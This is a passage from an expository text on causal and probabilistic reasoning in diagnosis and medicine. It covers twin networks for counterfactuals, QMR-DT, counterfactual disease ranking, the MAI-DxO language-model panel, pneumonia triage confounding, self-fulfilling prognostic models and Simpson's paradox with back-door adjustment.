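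Clearing the old observations is harmless here because the list already reflects what they implied. The same method would give 83% for the fuel gauge if the modeller included the gauge among the components. The altered network correctly gives the probability of each observation given the state of every component, which is all the planner needs from it. However, it is not a correct description of the truck, and Pernestål and colleagues warn against using it to answer arbitrary questions.

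They tested the planner by inserting faults into their model. Finding a plan guaranteed to be the best took 620 seconds, but the best plan found within about 60 seconds cost about the same. The planner assumes that every repair succeeds, that repairs cause no new damage, and that at most three faults occur at once. The simulation shared these assumptions, so it tested the search for a plan more than it tested the model of the truck.

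### What would have happened otherwise

The two-copy network can also answer counterfactual questions. Alexander Balke and Pearl introduced it for this purpose in 1994 and called it a twin network. For these questions, the second copy represents an alternative version of the same moment instead of a later one. Nobody can check a counterfactual the way a driver can check a prediction about a repair by looking at the gauge.

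*"What if?" in Probabilistic Logic Programming* (2023) divides the calculation into three steps. Abduction uses what actually happened to update the probabilities of the unknown factors, including the mechanisms. Action sets the variable in question to its alternative value by intervention. Prediction calculates the result in the altered network.

Suppose somebody saw the sprinkler on and the pavement wet, and wonders whether the pavement would have been wet with the sprinkler off. In the abduction step, the running sprinkler suggests the dry season, which leaves a 14.6% chance that it rained enough to wet the pavement on its own. Learning that the pavement is wet raises this slightly, to 16%. The action step turns the sprinkler off, so only rain can wet the pavement. The prediction is therefore 16%. This is lower than the 31.5% for turning the sprinkler off on a random day, because the day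 in question was probably in the dry season.

Abduction can take a lot of memory, because evidence makes the unknown factors depend on one another and the program has to store all their combinations. *Estimating Categorical Counterfactuals via Deep Twin Networks* (2021) gives this as the reason for using a twin network. A program can enter the facts in one copy of the network and the alternative action in the other, then run ordinary updating once.

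The answer still depends on the mechanisms, and the probability tables may not determine them. *Counterfactual Probabilities* (Balke and Pearl, 2013) gives an example in which Bob goes to 90% of the parties that Ann attends and stays away from 90% of those she misses. Neither of them is at tonight's party, and we want to know whether Bob would be there if Ann were. If he misses some of her parties because he is ill or has a paper to finish, the probability is 90%. But if the only exceptions are nights when he is angry with Ann and does the opposite of what she does, the probability is 100%. If he were angry tonight, he would have come, because she stayed away. His absence therefore shows that he isn't angry and would have gone if she had.

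Both stories fit everything we could learn by recording who attends which party. When the mechanisms are unknown, Balke and Pearl calculate the lowest and highest answers that fit the tables. For this party the range is 89% to 100%, which is narrow enough to be useful. Other ranges are wider. *Efficient Computation of Counterfactual Bounds* (2023) notes that computing such bounds is NP-hard in general, as is ordinary updating.

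Heckerman and Shachter's *Decision-Theoretic Foundations for Causal Reasoning* builds the same construction into influence diagrams. In its example, a doctor recommends a treatment, and the patient takes it and recovers. The question is whether the patient would have recovered if the doctor had advised against the treatment. One mechanism node describes how the patient responds to advice: some patients follow it, some do the opposite, some always take the treatment and some never do. Another describes how the treatment affects the patient. The program duplicates the recommendation, the treatment and the recovery, and both copies share the mechanisms, which the doctor's advice cannot change.

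Separating the mechanisms also lets us put a value on information about them. A smoker deciding whether to quit can't first observe whether he will get lung cancer, because that may depend on the decision. But if there were a test of how susceptible his lungs are to tobacco smoke, he could take it before deciding. Heckerman and Shachter calculate the value of knowing the mechanism exactly, which sets an upper limit on what he should pay for the test.

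## Medical diagnosis: the most probable disease and the disease that explains the symptoms

Some of the first large Bayesian networks were for medical diagnosis. They linked diseases to symptoms, and programs used them to rank diseases by how likely the patient was to have them. But a doctor usually wants to know what is making the patient ill. Many patients have a condition that plays no part in their complaint, and a ranking by probability can put that condition first.

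### Pathfinder and QMR-DT

In *Heckerthoughts* (2023), David Heckerman recalls that by the early 1980s the main remaining argument against using probability in expert systems was that nobody had built a successful one with it. He, Eric Horvitz and the pathologist Bharat Nathwani then built Pathfinder, which helped hospital pathologists diagnose lymph node diseases, of which there are more than 60. According to Heckerman's thesis, reissued as *Probabilistic Similarity Networks* (2019), experts tended to agree with one another on these diseases, but non-specialists disagreed with the experts up to half the time. A program that held an expert's probabilities could therefore help non-specialists.

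The first version treated the features of a tissue sample as independent once the disease was given, though its designers knew this was false. Two features that tend to appear together are partly the same evidence, but the program counted each in full. It still worked well, and the three founded a company, Intellipath, to build similar systems for every type of tissue.

Starting in 1985, Heckerman added the missing dependencies with a tool he called a similarity graph. The expert links diseases that are easy to confuse, then draws a small network for each linked pair, containing only the features that help tell the two apart. In a graph for sore throats, for example, one small network distinguishes strep throat from viral pharyngitis. The program merges these networks into a large one, so the expert never has to think about all the diseases at once.

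Pathfinder assumed that a patient had only one of its diseases, which simplified the calculations. That assumption is much less reasonable in general medicine, where a patient may have diabetes, gout and a chest infection at once. In 1991, researchers at Stanford published QMR-DT, a network for general internal medicine that allowed any combination of diseases. It had about 600 diseases in one layer and about 4,000 findings (symptoms, signs and test results) in the other, with arrows only from diseases to findings. The links came from an older diagnostic program, for which doctors had scored how often each disease produces each finding. The Stanford group converted these scores into noisy-OR probabilities and estimated the frequency of each disease from hospital statistics.

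### Why the exact answer takes so long

Six hundred diseases, each present or absent, can combine in 2⁶⁰⁰ ways, too many for any program to check one by one. With noisy-OR, the probability that a finding is absent is a product with one factor per disease. Since the diseases in QMR-DT are independent before any findings are observed, a program can account for absent findings one disease at a time.

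Findings that the patient does have are harder, because any of several diseases may be responsible. The program can still get the answer by subtraction. For two findings,

P(both present) = 1 − P(first absent) − P(second absent) + P(both absent)

Every term on the right concerns absent findings, so each is quick to calculate, but each additional positive finding doubles the number of terms. Two positive findings require four terms, 20 require about a million, and 40 require about a trillion.

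Jaakkola and Jordan (2011), in *Variational Probabilistic Inference and the QMR-DT Network*, which dates from 1999, report that exact calculation was feasible for only a few of their test cases. Under noisy-OR, the probability of a positive finding is 1 − e^(−x), where x is the sum of the contributions from the diseases present. They approximate this with the simpler e^(λx − c), choosing c so that the new curve touches the old one at one point and lies above it everywhere else. The exponential of a sum is a product, so the program can again handle the diseases one at a time.

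The result overestimates the probability of the findings, so the program adjusts λ for each finding to make the overestimate as small as possible. It can also treat some findings exactly and approximate the rest. This procedure gives the same answer every time, unlike random sampling, the method it was compared with in tests.

### Which disease would we have to cure?

The posterior probability of a disease is its probability given the findings. In *Improving the accuracy of medical diagnosis with causal machine learning*, Richens, Lee and Johri (2020) argue that diagnosis should not rank diseases by this probability. Their example is an elderly smoker with chest pain, nausea and fatigue. Emphysema is common among elderly smokers, so its posterior probability is high, but it is unlikely to have caused these symptoms. A good doctor would suggest something like angina. Smoking makes both emphysema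 and the symptoms more likely, so they are correlated in medical records even where neither causes the other.

Richens and colleagues define diagnosis as finding the diseases most likely to be causing the patient's symptoms, and set three requirements for a score that ranks them. The score should be proportional to the disease's posterior probability, since a disease the patient doesn't have can't be causing the symptoms. It should be zero for a disease that cannot cause any of the symptoms, and higher for a disease that explains more of them. The posterior probability meets only the first requirement.

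They propose two scores that meet all three. *Expected disablement* is the number of the patient's symptoms that we would expect to disappear if we cured the disease and changed nothing else:

sum over outcomes of (symptoms that disappear) × P(outcome | findings, do(disease = absent))

*Expected sufficiency* is the number that we would expect to remain if we removed every other possible cause, including causes outside the network:

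sum over outcomes of (symptoms that remain) × P(outcome | findings, do(all other causes = absent))

Both scores are counterfactual because they use the patient's actual findings to estimate what her symptoms would have been under an intervention. With one symptom, each score is a probability, but with several it is an expected number of symptoms and can exceed 1.

Suppose a symptom has only two possible causes, diseases A and B, which occur independently and combine by noisy-OR. Disease A is present in half of all patients but produces the symptom in only 5% of those who have it. Disease B is present in 5% of patients and produces the symptom in 90% of those who have it.

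| | Disease A | Disease B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability before the symptom appears | 50% | 5% |
| Chance of producing the symptom, if present | 5% | 90% |
| Posterior probability, given the symptom | 67% | 66% |
| Expected disablement | 0.35 | 0.64 |
| Expected sufficiency | 0.36 | 0.65 |

Disease A produces the symptom in 0.5 × 0.05 = 2.5% of all patients, and B produces it in 0.05 × 0.9 = 4.5%. The proportion with the symptom is therefore 1 − 0.975 × 0.955, or 6.9%. Curing A removes the symptom only when A is producing it and B is not, so the expected disablement of A is 0.025 × 0.955 / 0.069, or about 0.35. The same calculation for B gives 0.045 × 0.975 / 0.069, or about 0.64. The sufficiency scores are slightly higher because they include patients in whom both diseases are producing the symptom and curing just one would not remove it. These patients make up fewer than 2% of those with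 the symptom.

Among patients with the symptom, disease A has a slightly higher posterior probability than disease B. A is present in 67% of these patients, but it causes the symptom in only 36% and is present without causing it in the other 31%. B almost always causes the symptom when it is present in these patients. A doctor who wants to relieve the symptom and can treat only one disease should therefore treat B.

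The printer planner already distinguished between a faulty part and a part whose repair would get the printer working. For a single symptom, expected disablement is the probability that such a repair succeeds. Richens and colleagues wrote that they knew of no earlier approach to model-based diagnosis that used modern causal analysis, which seems a little unfair to the work on the printer planner. They added a score for several symptoms at once and a test against doctors.

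The scores are calculated with a two-copy network, in which the second copy represents the patient after the imagined cure. For noisy-OR networks, the calculation reduces to a formula with one term for every subset of the symptoms present. The exact posterior uses the same terms with different weights, so ranking diseases by these scores takes about as long as ranking them by posterior probability. The original network doesn't have to change.

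### 1,671 written cases and 44 doctors

Richens and colleagues worked at Babylon Health, a London company that offered automated diagnosis and triage. Their network had hundreds of variables in three layers, for risk factors, diseases and symptoms. The frequencies of the diseases and risk factors came from epidemiological data, and the strength of each link came from doctors and medical sources.

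A separate panel of doctors wrote 1,671 cases, each describing a typical patient with a particular disease, and other doctors checked that the cases were realistic. For each case, the program ranked all the diseases in its network, once by posterior probability and once by each counterfactual score. The two counterfactual scores gave almost identical results, so the figures here are for expected sufficiency.

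In the study's preprint, *Counterfactual diagnosis* (Richens, Lee and Johri, 2019), the true disease came first in 50.9% of cases under the posterior ranking and 53.4% under the counterfactual one. It was among the first five in 82.3% and 87.0% of cases, respectively. The gain was modest for the top-ranked disease and larger for the list of alternatives that a doctor would want to rule out. In lists of more than five diseases, the counterfactual ranking missed the true disease about 30% less often.

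The two rankings put the true disease in the same position in nearly three-quarters of cases. Where they differed, the counterfactual ranking placed the true disease higher in 412 cases and lower in 31. Its advantage was greatest for rare and very rare diseases.

| How common the true disease is | Cases | Average position, posterior | Average position, counterfactual | Cases where the counterfactual ranking was better |
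|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very common | 131 | 2.85 | 2.50 | 15% |
| Common | 413 | 2.71 | 2.32 | 19% |
| Uncommon | 546 | 3.72 | 3.01 | 25% |
| Rare | 353 | 4.35 | 3.72 | 29% |
| Very rare | 210 | 5.45 | 4.38 | 33% |
| Extremely rare | 18 | 4.22 | 3.56 | 28% |

The worked example suggests that this happens because a common disease can have a high posterior probability without causing any of the symptoms, and the disease it pushes down the list is likely to be rarer.

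For comparison, 44 doctors each diagnosed at least 50 of the cases. They could list as many possible diseases as they liked, and listed 2.58 on average. For each case, the program had to give a list as long as the doctor's, and an answer counted as correct if the list included the true disease. The doctors could also read free-text notes that the program did not receive.

The doctors were right 71.4% of the time on average, the posterior ranking 72.5% and the counterfactual ranking 77.3%. The posterior ranking was more accurate than 21 of the 44 doctors, tied with two and was less accurate than 21. The counterfactual ranking was more accurate than 32, tied with one and was less accurate than 11. (The article's text gives 12 instead of 11, but its table implies 11, which matches the total of 44.) Many of these differences were small. At 95% confidence, the counterfactual ranking was more accurate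 than 20 doctors and less accurate than four.

The program tended to do better than the doctors on hard cases and worse on easy ones. Richens and colleagues take this as a sign that a doctor and the program together would beat either alone, though they did not test the combination.

### How far to trust the result

The company that supplied the network also employed all three researchers, though the article originally declared no competing interests. *Author Correction* (Richens, Lee and Johri, 2021) changed that statement and put the code and data online, which other researchers previously had to request. The main comparison is partly protected from bias in the network, because both rankings used the same network and the panel wrote its cases independently of it. A badly chosen probability would usually hurt both rankings. The comparison with doctors lacks this protection, since a better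 or worse network would have raised or lowered the program's rank among them. According to the preprint, Babylon did not use this network for its customers.

The invented cases are a more serious worry. Richens and colleagues preferred them to hospital records because records contain wrong diagnoses, and a program tested on those would have some correct answers marked wrong. Medical educators assess doctors with written cases for similar reasons. But a doctor who writes a case starts from a disease and describes its effects on a patient, so the "true disease" is always the one that explains the symptoms. The test therefore favours counterfactual diagnosis. That is fair if diagnosis should look for the disease that explains the symptoms, but the test can't establish that it should.

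The true disease was also rare or very rare in about 35% of the cases, a larger share than a family doctor would see in a normal week. A more realistic mix would probably shrink the gain but would be unlikely to reverse it, because the counterfactual ranking did better in every row of the table. Even for very common diseases, it placed the true disease higher in 20 cases and lower in two.

The most serious objection is that both scores, like other counterfactuals, depend on mechanisms that the data may not determine, as Richens and colleagues acknowledge. They assume a noisy-OR model, which they treat as a description of how diseases act as well as a convenient way to fill in probability tables. Under that description, no disease suppresses a symptom that another would have caused.

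The effect of the assumed mechanism varies from case to case. In the example with diseases A and B, if we keep the probability tables but allow any mechanism that fits them, including one in which a disease sometimes suppresses the symptom, the expected disablement of A ranges from 0.35 to 0.38 and that of B from 0.64 to 0.66. B therefore scores well above A under any of these mechanisms. The range was similarly narrow in the example of Ann and Bob's parties, but it can be much wider in a network with many interacting causes.

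Noisy-OR is wrong for some symptoms, such as one that appears only when two diseases are both present. Neither disease is sufficient for that symptom, so both would score zero on expected sufficiency, although curing either one would remove the symptom. Richens and colleagues recommend using expected disablement in such cases. The modeller would also have to replace the noisy-OR tables.

Neither score measures how much a disease matters. An early tumour that has caused no symptoms scores zero on both, even though the patient would want to know about it. To choose a treatment, a doctor also needs the utilities of an influence diagram, and the posterior probability is the right quantity to combine with them when a dangerous disease has caused no symptoms.

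### Diagnosis by a panel of language models

MAI-DxO, the most prominent recent diagnostic system, uses language models instead of an explicit network. The models play a panel of doctors who question a patient, order tests and debate the diagnosis. The system therefore has to request the findings of each case, whereas Babylon's program received them all at once. Harsha Nori and colleagues at Microsoft published a study of MAI-DxO in *Science* in October 2026, and Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) announced the results.

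The benchmark, described in the preprint *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), turns 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into simulated consultations. The person or program being tested chooses the questions and the tests, each of which has a price, and must judge when there is enough evidence to name a disease. This is much the same problem as the printer planner's. The panel is supposed to weigh the expected value of a test against its cost, but by discussion rather than by averaging over a network's probabilities.

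MAI-DxO diagnosed 83% of the cases correctly. General physicians working alone diagnosed 36% correctly with textbooks and internet searches, and 22% without them, according to 박 (2026), in *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개*. On a separate set of cases from American emergency departments, the system scored 80% and the physicians 47%.

Much of the accuracy comes from the underlying models. In the 2025 preprint, the panel arrangement raised the accuracy of various commercial models by 11 percentage points on average. In *Microsoft каже, що їхній штучний інтелект перевершує діагностику лікарів у складних випадках*, Сизов (2026) reports that stronger models account for a large part of the later improvement, with OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 producing the best results. Begeek's *DxO* (2026) notes that the panel adds less in emergency cases.

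The comparison somewhat favors the system, because hospitals normally refer cases this difficult to specialists or teams, and neither took part. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) adds that a simulation cannot establish what happens to patients. Microsoft has arranged a study at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston to compare the system's recommendations with those of doctors treating real patients.

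These results count against the view that machine learning without causal reasoning would struggle to surpass human experts in certain domains. Richens and colleagues thought their 2020 findings supported that view. Microsoft's system beat generalists by a wide margin without anyone there having to draw a graph or ask a pathologist for thousands of probabilities. A language model also accepts any finding that someone can put into words, whereas QMR-DT could use only the 4,000 on its list.

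The models may still use causal knowledge. Medical textbooks are full of statements about what causes what, and a model trained on them may well have learned something that works like a causal network. *Critique of impure reason*, a review of how medical language models reason, praises the benchmark because it tracks a model's questions and spending as well as its final answer, which a multiple-choice exam can't do. But the benchmark can't settle whether a model has learned such a network, because several kinds of reasoning could produce a sensible series of tests and a correct diagnosis.

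The study also did not run a Bayesian network on the same 304 cases, so we don't know whether one would have done worse, or whether giving the panel a network would have helped. Babylon's 77% and Microsoft's 83% can't be meaningfully compared, because they come from different cases, different doctors and different rules for a correct answer.

An explicit network still has the advantage that a doctor can look up the number behind a recommendation, change it and see whether the recommendation changes. It also gives separate answers to whether the patient has a disease and whether curing it would help. Scoring a language model's final diagnosis doesn't show whether the model distinguishes those questions. Cases like the one with diseases A and B would test this better if the model had to choose which disease to treat.

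## Hospital records: pneumonia triage and kidney stones

Hospital records reflect what doctors decided as well as how ill their patients were. A program trained on them can learn how patients fared under the care they received, yet be badly wrong about how they would fare under different care. An American research project ran into this problem in the mid-1990s while preparing to test computer predictions on pneumonia patients.

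### Why asthma seemed to protect patients

The project's goal was to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that neural networks made the most accurate predictions. On one dataset they had an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a standard statistical method. The AUC (area under the curve) is the probability that a program gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

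The project also tried a program that learned human-readable rules. One rule was that a history of asthma lowers a patient's chance of dying from pneumonia. According to a first-hand account, *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the project's doctors thought the pattern was probably real. They consider asthma a serious risk factor, so asthmatics with pneumonia had probably been admitted straight to hospital, or even to intensive care. Asthmatics also tend to notice breathing problems early and seek help sooner. Their care was apparently so good that they died less often than other patients.

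The records came from 78 hospitals in 23 states and covered July 1987 to December 1988, according to *The use of misclassification costs to learn rule based decision support models* (Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues, 1995). They included 14,199 suitable adults with pneumonia, about 11% of whom died. Caruana and colleagues list the 46 features that the programs could use, which include age, blood pressure and X-ray findings but not intensive care.

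The important part of the graph has three arrows: asthma → intensive care, asthma → death and intensive care → death. Suppose that 5% of asthmatics die with intensive care and 30% die without it, and that 90% receive it (the numbers are invented). The death rate among asthmatics in the records is then

0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 30% = 7.5%

If about 10% of other patients die, asthmatics look like the safer group, because 7.5% of them die. A triage rule based on these figures would send asthmatics home, where 30% would die.

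This mistake is subtler than confusing correlation with causation. In this graph, asthma really does lower the death rate, because it gets patients into intensive care. The triage rule removes that benefit by changing how hospitals decide who gets intensive care, which makes it a soft intervention. To predict its effect, the agent replaces the old chance of intensive care with the new one:

P(death | asthma, new policy) = sum over kinds of care of P(care | asthma, new policy) × P(death | asthma, care)

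The prediction that 7.5% of asthmatics will die is correct only while doctors keep sending 90% of them to intensive care. If half received intensive care, 17.5% would die, and if none did, 30% would. In general, a prediction learned from records holds under the treatment policy in place when those records were made. Testing the program on more patients from the same hospitals would not reveal the problem, because doctors chose those patients' care in the same way.

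### Repairing the model

The team could have retrained the neural networks without asthmatics, removed the asthma feature, or changed the data so that every asthmatic counted as a death. They decided not to use the networks because nobody could tell what else the networks had learned. If pregnant women also received aggressive treatment, for example, a network might have recommended sending them home. The team instead used logistic regression, which had learned the same pattern about asthma but had a weight they could correct by hand.

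Caruana and colleagues later trained a more flexible model on the same records, whose parts doctors can inspect as graphs. It was slightly more accurate than the other methods they tried, and it too linked asthma with lower risk. It did the same for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, probably for similar reasons, although nobody had noticed this in the 1990s. Patients without a recorded blood urea test also had lower predicted risk, presumably because doctors rarely order the test for people who look healthy. A triage program that ran before anyone had ordered tests would therefore lower its risk estimate for every patient because the result was missing.

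Deleting the asthma term makes the model less dangerous, but it would still underestimate asthmatics' risk at home. In the example, it would predict a risk of about 10% for them, the same as for other patients, when their risk at home is 30%. To estimate that risk, the team would need records of which care each patient received, or a doctor's judgment.

Another option is to predict a different outcome. Cooper, Abraham and colleagues (2005), in *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia*, counted deaths, severe complications and some admissions to intensive care as dire outcomes. An asthmatic saved by intensive care could then count as high-risk. But this outcome partly depends on doctors' decisions, so a group that doctors admit to intensive care too readily would look sicker than it is.

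The intensive-care explanation comes from the doctors' judgment. The published figures don't show how many asthmatics went to intensive care or how many would have died at home. If some of the asthmatics' advantage came from seeking help sooner, they would keep that part of it even if the hospital sent them home.

### Accurate predictions that harm patients

A hospital that sent asthmatics home would soon see many more of them die than the program had predicted. Comparing predictions with outcomes does not always expose a harmful program, however. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes models whose use harms a group of patients while the models' AUC stays the same or rises.

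In one example, a cancer centre wants to give palliative radiotherapy to fewer dying patients because of its side effects, so it treats only those whom a model expects to live longest. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so the model predicts shorter survival for them. But fast-growing tumours also respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre stops treating the patients who would benefit and keeps treating those who would not.

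Suppose that half the patients have fast-growing tumours, and that the six-month survival rates are as follows (the numbers are invented).

| Policy | Survival, slow-growing | Survival, fast-growing | Survival, all patients | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treat everyone | 60% | 40% | 50% | 0.60 |
| Treat only slow-growing tumours | 60% | 20% | 40% | 0.71 |

Van Amsterdam and colleagues show in the 2023 preprint that the AUC of a model with two possible forecasts is the average of two fractions. Here they are the fraction of survivors who had the better forecast and the fraction of the dead who had the worse one. Both rise when more patients with fast-growing tumours die. The model then distinguishes survivors from non-survivors better because the new policy has made the two groups more different.

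Whether a rise in AUC is good or bad depends on the old policy and on whom the hospital now treats.

| Hospital now treats | Treated before | A higher AUC means | A lower AUC means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with good forecasts | everyone | harm | benefit |
| Patients with good forecasts | no one | benefit | harm |
| Patients with bad forecasts | everyone | benefit | harm |
| Patients with bad forecasts | no one | harm | benefit |

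If a hospital starts giving an effective drug to patients whom a model identifies as at high risk of a heart attack, it should expect the model's AUC to fall, because fewer of those patients will have one. If the hospital withdrew the model for that reason, patients would be worse off.

Calibration is a different measure of accuracy. A model is calibrated if, for example, 40% of the patients it gives a 40% chance of survival do survive. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a model which is calibrated both before and after a hospital starts using it has made no difference to outcomes. Either the hospital treats each group as it did before, or the change in treatment has no effect. In the radiotherapy example, checking calibration would reveal the harm, which the AUC does not show, since the model predicts 40% survival for fast-growing tumours and only 20% of these patients survive. But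 a helpful model would also become miscalibrated, because more patients would survive than it predicted. The hospital therefore has to check whether survival was higher or lower than predicted, and even that can mislead if something else changed at the same time.

These results apply to a simple setting with one two-valued feature, where the old policy was to treat everyone or no one. They don't cover the pneumonia case, where doctors had already taken asthma into account. The evidence is from proofs and simulations, not patient data. In the simulations, harmful models sometimes gained more than 0.1 in AUC even though the treatment effects were not extreme. The situation is also realistic in at least one respect, since doctors use prognostic scores for small cell lung cancer to avoid treating patients who seem unlikely to benefit.

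A policy based on forecasts can also stop a hospital from learning that the policy is wrong. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* gives the example of ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. Suppose a hospital refuses ECMO to patients whose predicted chance of survival is below 10%, including some who have had stem-cell transplants. If the machines improve, the hospital won't find out that these patients could now benefit, because none of them receives the treatment.

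*The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* points out that even a correct prediction can change how an outcome comes about without changing the outcome. If doctors respond by withdrawing treatment from a patient who would have died anyway, the death looks the same as one that treatment could have prevented. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests giving less statistical weight to outcomes that earlier predictions influenced. This can reduce the bias, but it can't supply treatment results for a kind of patient whom nobody treats any more.

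### A doctor who tries to learn from a prediction

Perhaps a careful doctor could avoid these mistakes by asking where a prediction came from. In *2-Step Agent*, Nyberg, Tugnoli and colleagues (2026) consider a doctor whose software predicts that a cancer patient has two months to live. If the software learned from patients who had little treatment, heavier treatment might help. If it learned from patients who had the heaviest treatment available, palliative care might be better. The doctor has to know how those patients were treated before acting on the prediction.

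In this model, the doctor is a perfectly rational agent with a Bayesian network of how the software's training data arose. The agent cannot see the data, but it knows which features the software uses, how many patients the data included and what kind of statistical model the software fitted. It first uses the software's prediction to update its beliefs about past treatments and how well they worked. It then calculates the effect of each available treatment as an intervention, and chooses one.

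In the simulations, survival in months follows a simple equation, apart from a small random error:

survival = 12 − 0.1 × weight + dose

Each unit of the drug thus adds one month. Past doses were one-eighth of the patient's weight plus about two units, so a patient weighing 80 received 12 units on average. The software, trained on 1,000 patients, predicts survival from weight alone. For a weight of 80 it predicts 12 − 8 + 12 = 16 months. The doctor must choose between 10 and 20 units for a new patient, and gives 20 if the expected gain over 10 is more than five months. The true gain from the extra ten units is ten months.

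The doctor knows the first two terms of the equation, so the other 12 months of predicted survival must equal the average past dose times the effect of each unit. If the doctor knows that past doses averaged 12 units, they correctly infer that each unit adds one month. But a doctor who is wrongly sure that the average was 30 infers only 0.4 months per unit, expects the larger dose to add four months, and gives the smaller one. The patient loses ten months. This doctor would have given the larger dose if they had started with the right belief about the drug and never seen the prediction.

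Nyberg and colleagues varied one belief at a time and ran 50 simulations for each value. When the doctor was wrong only about how well the drug worked, the doctor corrected the error after seeing the prediction, and outcomes improved. When the doctor was wrong about past doses, the prediction could make outcomes worse. Increasing the number of patient characteristics to as many as 32 made almost no difference. When the software used a badly chosen equation, a moderate error about the patients' weights could also do harm.

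Even perfectly calibrated predictions can leave the right decision unclear. Suppose treatment raised average survival by one month. The average past dose may have been one unit above some reference level, with each unit adding a month, or one unit below it, with each unit taking away a month. The predictions are the same in both cases, but doctors should raise the dose in the first case and lower it in the second.

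The simulations used invented data, linear equations and one prediction per doctor, so they can't show how often real doctors make this mistake. But they show that better reasoning alone won't prevent it. In the dose example, the software's supplier could prevent the mistake by reporting how much of the drug the patients in its data had received.

### Kidney stones and Simpson's paradox

An agent with records of treatments as well as outcomes can often do better. In a 1986 study, Charig and colleagues reported the results of two treatments for kidney stones. Treatment A was open surgery, and treatment B removed the stone through a small puncture in the back.

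| | Treatment A | Treatment B |
|---|---|---|
| Small stones | 81 of 87 (93%) | 234 of 270 (87%) |
| Large stones | 192 of 263 (73%) | 55 of 80 (69%) |
| All stones | 273 of 350 (78%) | 289 of 350 (83%) |

B did better overall, but A did better for both small and large stones. This reversal is called Simpson's paradox, although Pearl notes that Karl Pearson had discovered it by 1899. It happened here because large stones are harder to treat, and doctors used A for 77% of the large stones but only 24% of the small ones. A's overall success rate therefore mostly reflects difficult cases.

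In the graph, stone size influences both the treatment and its success, and the treatment also influences success. To calculate the effect of giving everyone A, the agent cuts the arrow from size to treatment. Small stones then make up 357 of the 700 cases, or 51%, whichever treatment the agent chooses:

P(success | do(A)) = 0.51 × 93% + 0.49 × 73% = 83%

P(success | do(B)) = 0.51 × 87% + 0.49 × 69% = 78%

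Treatment A is about five percentage points ahead of B in the adjusted figures, but about five behind in the overall figures. With only 700 patients, the adjusted difference is uncertain (95% confidence interval about −1 to 12 points). The choice between the treatments should also depend on pain, cost and recovery time, which these figures leave out.

If 80% of another hospital's patients have small stones and everything else is the same, the same calculation gives expected success rates of 89% for A and 83% for B. Pearl and Elias Bareinboim developed general rules for deciding when results carry over from one place to another. The modeller marks the mechanisms that may differ between the two places, then uses the rules to determine whether the available data can make up for the differences.

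### The back-door rule

The agent doesn't always need to adjust for every parent of the treatment. A back-door path is a path between the treatment X and the outcome Y that begins with an arrow into X, such as treatment ← size → success. These paths can create a correlation between treatment and outcome that isn't an effect of the treatment. A set of variables Z is enough for adjustment if it meets two conditions:

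- No variable in Z is a descendant of X.
- Z blocks every back-door path from X to Y.

To derive the formula, start by dividing the patients according to Z:

P(y | do(x)) = sum over z of P(y | do(x), z) × P(z | do(x))

Since X has no effect on Z, the last factor is simply P(z). Once Z is known, no back-door path remains open, so the only remaining connection between X and Y is the effect of X. Setting X then has the same implications for Y as observing it, and P(y | do(x), z) equals P(y | x, z). The result is

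P(y | do(x)) = sum over z of P(y | x, z) × P(z)

This formula uses only quantities from the records, which must include cases of each treatment for every value of Z. If doctors had never used B for large stones, the records would contain no data for calculating B's success rate on large stones.

The graph must also be right. If doctors avoided open surgery for frail patients, and frailty also made treatment less likely to succeed, adjusting for stone size alone would make open surgery look better than it is. Recordings of human drivers and an agent's records of its own choices can also omit causes that affect both the choice and its outcome.

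### When adjusting gives the wrong answer

It might seem safest to adjust for everything in the records, but this can create an error where there was none.

Suppose that the top two rows of the kidney-stone table recorded bleeding after treatment instead of stone size, and that doctors had assigned the treatments at random. Serious bleeding then occurred in 263 of the 350 patients given A, but only 80 of the 350 given B. Treatment A therefore causes much more bleeding, which makes success less likely. The overall success rates are now the right ones to compare, and B is better, by 83% to 78%. Adjusting for bleeding would leave out the harm that A does by causing it, and would make A look like the better treatment.

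The numbers in this table are the same as before, so no calculation on them can show which treatment to prefer. That depends on whether the third variable influences the treatment or the treatment influences it.

Adjusting for a collider can make two equally effective treatments look very different. Suppose treatments A and B both succeed 80% of the time, and equal numbers of patients are randomly assigned to each. Of the patients whose treatment succeeds, 60% of those given A return for a follow-up visit, because their surgeon asks them to, compared with 10% of those given B. Of the patients whose treatment fails, 90% return, whichever treatment they received.

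| | Success with A | Success with B |
|---|---|---|
| Came back | 73% | 31% |
| Did not come back | 94% | 97% |
| Everyone | 80% | 80% |
| Adjusted for coming back | 84% | 67% |

Among the patients who returned, most of those who had treatment B came back because it had failed, while many who had treatment A came back for a routine check. Adjusting for the return visit makes A look 17 or 18 points better, even though the treatments work equally well. Studying only the patients who returned would be even more misleading.

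Adjusting for a variable can bias the comparison even if that variable comes before the treatment. Suppose that wealthy patients are more likely to see a specialist and more likely to choose treatment A. Patients with a hidden metabolic disorder are also more likely to see a specialist, and their stones are harder to treat. The specialist visit is then a collider, so adjusting for it biases the comparison unless the agent also adjusts for wealth or the disorder.

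### Using a mechanism when a common cause is hidden

The agent can sometimes calculate a treatment's effect on an outcome even when nobody recorded a common cause of the two. Suppose that a hospital has a fast-track ward for pneumonia whose only advantage is that patients usually get antibiotics earlier. Doctors send half the patients there, mostly the sicker ones, but don't record how ill each patient looks. Within each ward, the timing of the antibiotics depends on the nurses' workload and not on how ill the patient is. The numbers are invented.

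| Ward | Antibiotics | Share of ward's patients | Death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast-track | early | 90% | 17% |
| Fast-track | late | 10% | 34% |
| Ordinary | early | 30% | 8% |
| Ordinary | late | 70% | 16% |

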